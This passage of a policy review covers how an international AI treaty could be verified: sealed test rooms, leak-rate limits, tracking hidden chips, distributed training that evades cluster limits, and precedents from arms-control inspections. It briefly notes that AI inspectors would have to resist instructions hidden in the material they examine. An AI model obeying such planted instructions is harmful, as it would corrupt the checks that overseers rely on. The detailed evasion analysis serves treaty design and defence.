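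*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such an environment to test a model without showing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the model's owner. Both parties check the attestation, then upload their encrypted files. The program inside runs the tests and produces a single overall result. The processor signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model and the tests, and the statement goes into a public log.

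The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. With AI chips that support this protection, the researchers expect the overhead to fall to about a factor of five, which an inspection agency could tolerate.

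Trusting the hardware vendor is the harder problem, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that both parties have to do it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's protection for AI chips as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Researchers published attacks on this kind of protection in 2025 and 2026. One of them defeated the latest versions from all three major chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

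Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a single compromised environment can leak them. In a treaty between rivals, attestation is therefore most useful as an extra layer inside a guarded room, where an attacker would also have to get past physical security.

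### A sealed room with three computers

MIRI's working paper assumes that rival states will not agree on a chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon. The change adds no components and is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, three decades of work produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. In the paper's design, each side therefore brings its own computer, and the only parts that both sides have to trust contain no electronics.

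A check has six steps:

1. The operator keeps the evidence, and the verifier holds only the hashes from the network taps. The operator also keeps a list of what each stretch of hashes covers. Under one of the paper's example rules, operators would also commit to every checkpoint.
2. The verifier chooses some of the hashes, largely at random, and sends its choice into the room through an optical fibre that carries light only inwards.
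3. The operator supplies the matching data. Splitters pass identical copies to three separate computers. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. They have different suppliers and run different software.
4. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
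5. The computers compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
6. The agreed answer passes through a relay that the operator controls. The relay reads the light signal and sends it afresh on its own schedule, which removes any message hidden in the signal's shape or timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the relay changed nothing else.

If the sample complies with the rules, the answer can contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If it doesn't, the answer can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

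An operator would have to fool the verifier's own computer to get a forbidden model approved. The verifier could steal secrets only by getting them past the operator's computer, which checks the output against the expected answer, or by leaking them through the walls of the enclosure. Both sides need to inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosure. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either side can take a splitter to a laboratory and replace it with another.

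Repeating AI calculations takes powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Each side therefore pairs ordinary AI chips with a very simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer gives the chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed result. Without that result, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

The operator fails the check outright if the requested data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, or the three computers disagree, an investigation follows, since the cause may be a technical fault.

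Nobody has built the complete room. The paper leaves open how to install the computers, power them and load new software securely. The design also suits narrow questions better than exploration. Three computers can easily agree on whether two files match. But testers looking for an unknown dangerous ability want to try something, read the answer and follow up, which they cannot do if only a verdict leaves the room. The paper suggests that AI inspectors could do this work inside, but they would have to resist instructions hidden in the material they examine.

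### How much a slow leak can carry

Any real room may leak a little, through radio waves, sound, power cables or cooling pipes. The time a secret takes to escape is its size in bits divided by the rate of the leak. For a terabyte of weights and a leak of 1 kilobit per second, this gives

(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10³ bits per second) = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

A smaller model takes less time to leak. In its survey of hidden channels, MIRI calculates that leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits per second. Most models would be out of date by then.

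Describing training methods takes far less data than storing the weights. Three pages of text take up about 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, and would leak in 80 seconds at 1 kilobit per second, or within a day at 1 bit per second. The room would have to leak no more than about 22 bits a day for the full text to take ten years to get out.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of the most important advances in AI fit into a few sentences or lines of code, so even a short text can be very valuable. A thief can use a stolen model's weights at once, but a stolen method can improve every later model. Applying the method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, which a rival state in an AI treaty would probably have.

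The acceptable leak rate therefore depends on who might be sending the data. In the operator's main halls, the verifier worries about hidden training and smuggled weights, and a few kilobits per second is too slow to be much use for either. MIRI estimates that metal enclosures, jammers, filters and sensors could hold leaks to that rate for $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, less than 1 per cent of the price of the hardware. In the sealed room, the verifier's own programmable computers read the operator's secrets, so a leak of even a few bits could matter.

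A standard formula shows how much stricter the protection would have to be:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum leak rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available to the sender, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If B is 1 gigahertz, the noise must be 1.4 million times as strong as the signal to limit the leak to 1 kilobit per second, and nearly six trillion times as strong to limit it to 22 bits a day.

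Existing shielded enclosures come close to the protection needed. According to MIRI, some that follow a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by a factor of about ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. If the signal started out as strong as the noise, jamming would only have to lower the signal-to-noise ratio by a further factor of about 600. But openings for air, power and cables make such shielding harder to achieve around AI hardware, and this calculation covers only radio. The room would need comparable protection for every other channel that could leak information.

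The verifier's computer could also leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, because the resulting disagreement is a signal. The working paper counts each fault as one bit and proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate. At one fault a day, leaking the three pages would take more than 200 years. But the choice of which check to get wrong can carry several more bits, so the maximum rate should be lower than this figure suggests.

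People can leak information much faster. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and careless talk as highly feasible threats at every level of attacker. An inspector who reads training code for an afternoon can memorize a method and leave with it, whatever the enclosure. It would therefore be safer for software in the sealed room to examine the training code and data. Human inspectors could still query the finished model in a separate session, which requires much less knowledge of how the developer made it.

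### RAND's secure data centre as a yardstick

The protection such a room needs is usually called Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale that the US research organisation RAND introduced in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known.

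RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for buildings that would run finished models at this level. The design strictly separates the computer systems into parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would prove mathematically that each does exactly what its specification requires. The design would also keep features as few and simple as possible.

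RAND believes developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The centre would be inconvenient to use because it would have few outside connections, its software would stay fixed, and hardly anyone could enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

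A room for testing a rival's weights would need at least this much protection. It is harder to secure in one respect, because it contains an adversary's computer, while RAND's design is meant to keep adversaries out. It is also much smaller than a data centre, possibly only three racks, so guards can watch it far more closely. Fixed software would seriously limit inspectors, who have to update their tests as models improve. Both sides would need to agree on how new test programs enter the room.

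### Matching the tested, trained and deployed model

The results mean little unless the declared run produced the weights in the room and the operator goes on to use those same weights. To test whether the weights came from the declared run, the computers in the room check the file against the operator's commitment to the final checkpoint, and repeating the last segments of training links that checkpoint to the rest of the run.

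Developers often convert a model before they use it, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits, which changes the file's hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the protected program does the conversion itself and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. The computers in a sealed room could do the same. Inspectors should still test the converted version, since it may behave differently. The compressed model in the prototype scored 51.4 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, although other differences in the set-up also contributed to the gap.

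To link the tested model to the deployed one, attesting chips can sign every answer they produce. In *Attestable Audits*, the signed statement ties the answer to the user's prompt, the model's hash and its test result. If trusted chips aren't available, random samples of recorded traffic can be rerun in the sealed room with the tested weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes that operators commit to the software around a model.

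If 10,000 samples all match, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that other models produced less than 0.03 per cent of the traffic. That rules out replacing the model wholesale, but in the paper's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03 per cent of those is about five million. A small team could secretly do a lot of work with an untested model before sampling at this rate was likely to expose it.

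### What other states may learn

An agency has to tell its members something, or they would have no reason to believe it ran the tests. MIRI's draft treaty would allow other states to receive a summary. A useful summary would include at least the model's hash, the name and version of each test, whether the model stayed below the agreed limit, and whether it matched the declared run. The model's owner could receive the full results.

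Exact scores are sensitive because they would show a rival how far ahead or behind it is, and a high score for a dangerous ability would show that a model is worth stealing. A pass or fail result reveals less, but the answers to many narrow questions can together reveal a lot of detail. The working paper mentions a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may only answer true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand well-chosen questions could extract 2,000 bits, enough for a short description of a method. An agreement therefore has to limit the questions as well as the answers.

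The operator can't review all the questions in advance, because it could then train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues would open the testing system to inspection but keep the content of the tests secret. They also call for research on ways to show that a secret test does only what its author declares. Until such methods exist, the operator's main protection is the fixed answer format, which limits what a dishonest test can reveal.

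A failed check calls for more disclosure, and the parties should agree in advance on how much. An inspector might first learn only which hash failed, then see the result of a second run on different hardware, and finally examine the data in the room. This would give the operator a chance to clear up a technical fault without exposing its secrets. But this sequence would be hard to reconcile with the unfiltered reporting in the annotated version of MIRI's draft.

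## Training hidden at undeclared or scattered sites

Checks in a sealed room can show that a model came from its declared run, but the same state could be training another model on chips that inspectors don't know about. Suppose it owns a million H100s, declares 990,000 of them and gives inspectors everything they ask for. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the other 10,000 chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, and the inspectors' records of the declared chips would contain no discrepancies.

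In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposals by whether they aim to prevent the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, or find existing undeclared chips. Most of the proposals concentrate on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous training takes less computation. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

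### From the factory to the register

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking enough for new chips, since governments could halt production if it failed and nobody could currently hide such a factory.

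To find chips that have already been sold, inspectors would have to start from sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million. Public counts can be wrong by that much. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

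China's stock is especially uncertain because smugglers supply part of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power, implying a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.7 million from a count of supply that includes access to Western cloud services, and 2.8 million from a rougher estimate of demand. China could declare its smuggled chips when it joined a treaty, but inspectors could not check that declaration against the manufacturers' customer records.

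Registration would replace these estimates with a list that inspectors can check on site, by comparing the chips in each building with the declared ones. The register would also have to record every chip that is sold, moved or scrapped. Future chips could help show where they are by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Most chips now in use lack this function, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

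### What satellites and power records can find

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large site that its owner left off the register. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the visible signs fade as the site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, unusual for such a small building | Good, unless the owner hides the site |
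| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Almost none from outside |

The limit of about 10,000 comes from a single public experiment, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, so sites below 10 megawatts could be detectable.

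Electricity records alone may not identify a data centre, because refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and an agency could plausibly investigate them all. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. The agency would also need the local utility's cooperation to get the records, and a cheating government could prevent that.

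An owner who actively hides a site has a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

### Plan A's estimate of the hidden share

*Introducing Plan A* reports that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent for a secret project. The scenario's analysis estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, if the United States carried out the plan competently and China began diverting chips a year before the deal.

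The estimate relies on customer records and on the fact that most AI chips are in enormous data centres. It also assumes competent enforcement and a much larger stock of chips than today's. In an online discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project said that in one branch of the scenario the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

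The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for are about 5 per cent of the present stock, more than three times Plan A's 1.5 per cent. By 2029, the same million would be 0.5 per cent of the scenario's total. The hidden share can therefore fall as the world builds more monitored chips, even if no one finds any of the hidden ones.

A small share would still allow very large training runs. At the speed assumed above, 500,000 H100s in one cluster would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 80 minutes and 10²⁶ in six days. Runs this large would defeat MIRI's fixed ceiling on training. Plan A tolerates them because the monitored projects would have hundreds of times as much computing power. Its team calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

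Readers of the scenario disputed that calculation from both sides. One asked why a hidden project would need over ten years when the leading companies in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence at the time of the pause, and the project could use the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to publish. The team member replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that Plan A deliberately slows work on better algorithms. If algorithms matter more than the team assumes, the safe period could be much shorter.

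Another reader thought the danger was exaggerated. This reader estimated that in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project, and expected the project's chips to wear out after about five years. These were personal judgements, but chip failures would matter in any agreement that stopped the supply of replacements. The AI Futures Project remains very uncertain about its estimates, and its members disagreed about hidden projects while they wrote the scenario.

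### Why MIRI's limit is 16 chips

The groups of up to 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered are far too small for a satellite to recognise, but they train slowly. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, about 40 per cent of peak speed in a 16-bit format, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would reach MIRI's lower and upper limits on training after:

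10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or 18 days
10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years

An 8-bit format would halve these times.

This calculation holds only if the groups work separately. Under MIRI's definition, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. The rule therefore already forbids training across many small sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the rule may be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger run.

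### Splitting a run between small sites

Ordinary internet connections used to be too slow for large training runs, but low-communication methods have changed this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates an evader whose sites each stay within the 16-chip limit and have a 100-megabit connection, which is slower than the average American household's download speed.

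The simulated runs last up to 740 days. Beyond a certain length, a run is no longer worthwhile, because a later one with better chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake it. Rahman assumes that a treaty would hold yearly growth in these three to 6, 50 and 3 per cent:

T = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

At current growth rates, the same formula gives about four and a half months. A treaty that slows progress therefore gives cheaters more time to finish a run, although it also gives inspectors more time to find them.

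The simulator then estimates how much a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model:

equivalent FLOP = FLOP performed × η × χ

The factor η covers the losses from scattering the work, mainly because copies of the model drift apart. The factor χ covers the effect of limited memory. Small sites can hold only a fairly small model, and training it on ever more data brings less and less improvement. The cheapest arrangements were:

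| FLOP after scattering losses | Sites | Chips | Equivalent FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The GH200 is a relative of the H100 with more memory, and the A100 is an older, slower chip. Scattering a run of 10²⁵ FLOP roughly triples its cost, and the increase is much steeper for larger runs. About 2,000 H100s at one site, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed in an 8-bit format, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days. The scattered run needs almost 40 times as many chips to do the same, and even then its model would only be as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

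The figures for small runs are the best supported. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's upper limit. For larger runs, Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. The simulation also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs and loses no time to faulty machines. Rahman is confident that scattered runs can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP.

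Monitoring internet traffic would help little. Each site can contribute to a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second, and the operator can vary the traffic to disguise it. Slower connections would make the run far more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow ordinary households' connections too, because the sites could be among them.

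An evader could also try to train on phones and computers instead of AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many to use in secret.

### A second limit, on memory

MIRI's April post presented early results of this research, and Rahman's paper followed in May. Both propose adding a limit on memory, because a limit on speed alone favours slower chips with more memory. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, compared with 1,280 GB for the H100s. Under the proposed rule, any cluster with more than 1,280 GB would have to be registered.

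The April post and the paper both estimate that an evader would need about five times as many sites under the new limit. The post estimates that the cost would nearly double for "frontier-scale" models, while the paper estimates a rise of roughly 50 per cent for a 10²⁵ FLOP model. The different scales may explain the gap. The post concludes that the limit closes the loophole and that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. The paper more cautiously describes the limit as a way to make evasion more expensive and easier to detect.

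The paper's own figures support the cautious view. The cheapest way to pass 10²⁴ FLOP uses two groups of 16 H100s. Each group has exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so neither would have to register under the new rule. Anyone with $1.6 million and two years could still exceed MIRI's ceiling. MIRI expects an illegal network to need tens of thousands of sites, but even the largest run in the table needs fewer than 5,000. A register of individual chips, including those in small groups, would work better than another limit on clusters. Inspectors could then see who owned each group, though they would still have to prove that the groups had worked together.

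### Better algorithms make smaller sites matter

If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, a site that needs N chips today will need about N / aᵗ after t years to train an equally capable model in the same time. The table shows how long it would take for the number to fall from 10,000 H100s, which satellites can usually find, to 1,000, which they usually cannot:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time from 10,000 chips to 1,000 |
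|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold, Rahman's figure for pre-training today | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold, the estimate by Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |

Even the slowest rate would eventually undermine the 16-chip exemption. After ten years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 6 × 10²⁵ today, and one unregistered group could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. Lower limits would help, but they would cover more and more ordinary users. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that deals of this kind become impossible once the kind of equipment a university has can train a dangerous model.

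### What insiders and spies can add

Insiders can reveal what satellites miss, such as why a company bought its chips and whether small sites are working together. They could also give inspectors addresses, purchase records or copies of the training code, which would be much stronger evidence than an unexplained group of 16 chips. Rahman suggests adapting the US programme for financial whistleblowers, which protects them from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. Such a programme could begin at once because it doesn't depend on new hardware.

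The more people an operation involves, the more likely it is that at least one will report it, just as more random inspections make detection more likely. If each person independently has a 0.1 per cent probability of reporting, ten people produce a report only 1 per cent of the time, while 5,000 people do so 99 per cent of the time. Thousands of small sites would need many technicians, but the two sites that can pass MIRI's ceiling might need only a handful. In a state project, fear of punishment would also make each person less likely to report. If that probability fell to 0.01 per cent, even 5,000 people would produce a report only 39 per cent of the time. Rahman accordingly rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states.

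Intelligence services can look for unusual purchases, intercept messages and recruit people inside a project. A private company would struggle to spend $441 million on chips unnoticed, even if it split the purchase into many small ones. A government can hide such spending more easily, and $1.6 million would attract little notice anywhere. Intelligence services may be unable to show their evidence without exposing its source, in which case it would be most useful for telling inspectors where to look. If a run is scattered, inspectors should visit the suspected sites at the same time, because a run that uses newer training methods can continue after losing some sites, and the operator could use any warning to clear out the rest.

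## Inspectors on site: arms-control precedents and proposals for AI laboratories

Unlike whistleblowers and spies, foreign inspectors can enter a site with its owner's consent under an agreement, as they have for decades under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under those treaties, the host has to prove one fact about a site while hiding much of what else happens there.

### At the gates of two missile plants

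The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. To confirm that production had stopped, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets to a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence but could not enter the plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

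The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two had similar first stages and left in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the second stage inside the closed railcar. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

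Even this narrow measurement caused a crisis. In February 1990, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety rules. On 9 March, they moved three missiles out of the plant without a scan, although they opened one missile's canister. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CargoScan was in use by the end of March, almost 21 months after the inspectors had arrived. Many AI training runs would start and finish in that time.

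The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also protected secrets. Each side could reject inspectors the other proposed. The host examined their equipment on arrival, and both sides had to be present to open the store where it was kept. During most other INF inspections, only the host could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission, which kept the information from the public but not from the rival state.

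AI inspectors could also watch the exits and check for one thing, for example with network taps at a data centre's boundary. But they could not rely on size, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a pocket-sized drive, whereas the inspectors at Magna had to measure only vehicles large enough to hold a missile stage. Watching the exits would also be less effective for AI because a model can do AI research without leaving the building, while a missile is of little use until it leaves the factory.

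### Nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, according to the IAEA, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with public information. Facilities list all their nuclear material, and the agency checks whether the amounts balance:

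unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Compute accounting applies the same idea to chip-hours. The idea would not work for weights, because copying a checkpoint would not cause a discrepancy in the accounts.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites. An operator that wiped its disks and removed its chips would leave nothing comparable in the building to identify the model it had trained there.

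Inspectors at AI laboratories could also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's upper limit in less than a month, and the operator could copy the finished model immediately.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools one by one for use with AI. The study asks how difficult each would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. It discusses three in detail:

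| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A searchable collection of research papers, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High | Nobody has to give consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Depends on developers' willingness |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Requires an agency that can demand it |

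These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. The inventory would be the most useful of the three for a treaty, and the treaty could create the agency that the inventory needs. None of the three tools would show whether a checkpoint is genuine.

### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has long used managed access, the arrangement that Daley's agreement would adopt. Besides routine visits, any member can request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Under the rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances. It may also ask inspectors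 to choose a certain number of buildings to enter. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

That last duty would carry over well. A developer that refused to show its training code could still let computers in a sealed room repeat part of the run. Sampling would be much harder to adapt. A chemical sample can prove a violation without giving the inspector the plant's stock or its production method, while a copied checkpoint is the entire product. The weights alone also don't show what the model can do. Logging off the computers is a minor precaution in a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory it would leave inspectors little to examine.

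The right to demand an inspection also has little value if states don't use it, and by 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Showing only whether a warhead matches

Detailed radiation measurements can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but they can also reveal its design. Weapons scientists have therefore developed information barriers, in which sealed electronics compare a detector's radiation measurements with a recording from a reference warhead or with agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A green or red light shows whether the object passed, and the inspector never sees the measurements.

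A sealed room for checkpoints would use the same principle, and hashes are simpler to compare than radiation measurements. Both methods depend on a trustworthy reference. A green light shows that a warhead resembles the reference warhead, so someone must first establish that the reference is genuine. Similarly, inspectors must establish that a hashed checkpoint came from the declared run.

The comparison between warheads and checkpoints fails when a treaty requires destruction. A state that dismantles a warhead under supervision has one fewer, but deleting a checkpoint doesn't rule out other copies, which work as well as the original and emit no radiation for a detector to find.

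### Who did the inspecting

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutions were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

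The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new organisation that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, supported by site visits. The data cover what states accepted, which is weaker evidence of what worked. They also fit a different first step, a bilateral agreement between Washington and Beijing. The annotated version of MIRI's draft follows the bilateral pattern by placing American and Chinese inspectors at each site.

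No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To avoid the same outcome for AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. The triggers would have to be more reliable than a single reading from a site power meter. The convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so the rules for AI inspections would need constant revision.

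### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes much broader access than these treaties gave. Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could question employees and examine the hardware.

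The inspectors would first check whether the jobs that used the most computing served forbidden research. They could limit how long AI agents worked on their own and stop them from starting training runs. They could also measure how much a model improved through post-training and permit post-training only for certain purposes, such as safety or medicine.

Choussat and Khoja, of the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue that none of this requires new technology. Companies already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could search these records for possible violations, so inspections could start before secure chips or sealed rooms were ready. Inspectors might also learn what a team planned to train next, which no checkpoint can show.

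However, the company controls those logs, and a company working with its government could edit them or keep a secret project off its normal systems. Interviews and unannounced visits would make concealment riskier, but inspectors would still need network taps and early commitments to check that the records were complete. Read-only access also doesn't protect the weights, so inspectors should be able to query a model but not read its files.

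Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets but expect rival states to obtain many of them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. Spies can bribe or threaten staff and break into networks. Lohn (2026), in testimony on Chinese cyber operations, describes hacking as one of several methods China uses to acquire American technology. Still, a thief usually gets only part of the material and may not know what is missing, whereas whole-lab inspection would provide a current and nearly complete record.

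In a discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on LessWrong, a reader objected that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites. The reply was that refusing access would itself justify coercion or sabotage, as has happened with nuclear enrichment plants. That threat might work against a weaker state, but between the United States and China it could turn a dispute over access into a military crisis.

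### Access that reassures also exposes

States seldom agree to such access, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest benefit the state can get for complying with the deal, G is how much better off it is if it cheats successfully than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying.

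Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, τ must be at least 22 per cent. If λ doubles to 20 per cent and the other values stay the same, τ must be at least 63 per cent. Faster training would raise λ, so inspectors would need more access to deter cheating.

More access also gives the monitoring state information it could use in a conflict. If it learns enough, it may do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting its advantage. An agreement therefore needs a level of access that reassures the monitoring state without endangering the monitored one, and sometimes no such level exists.

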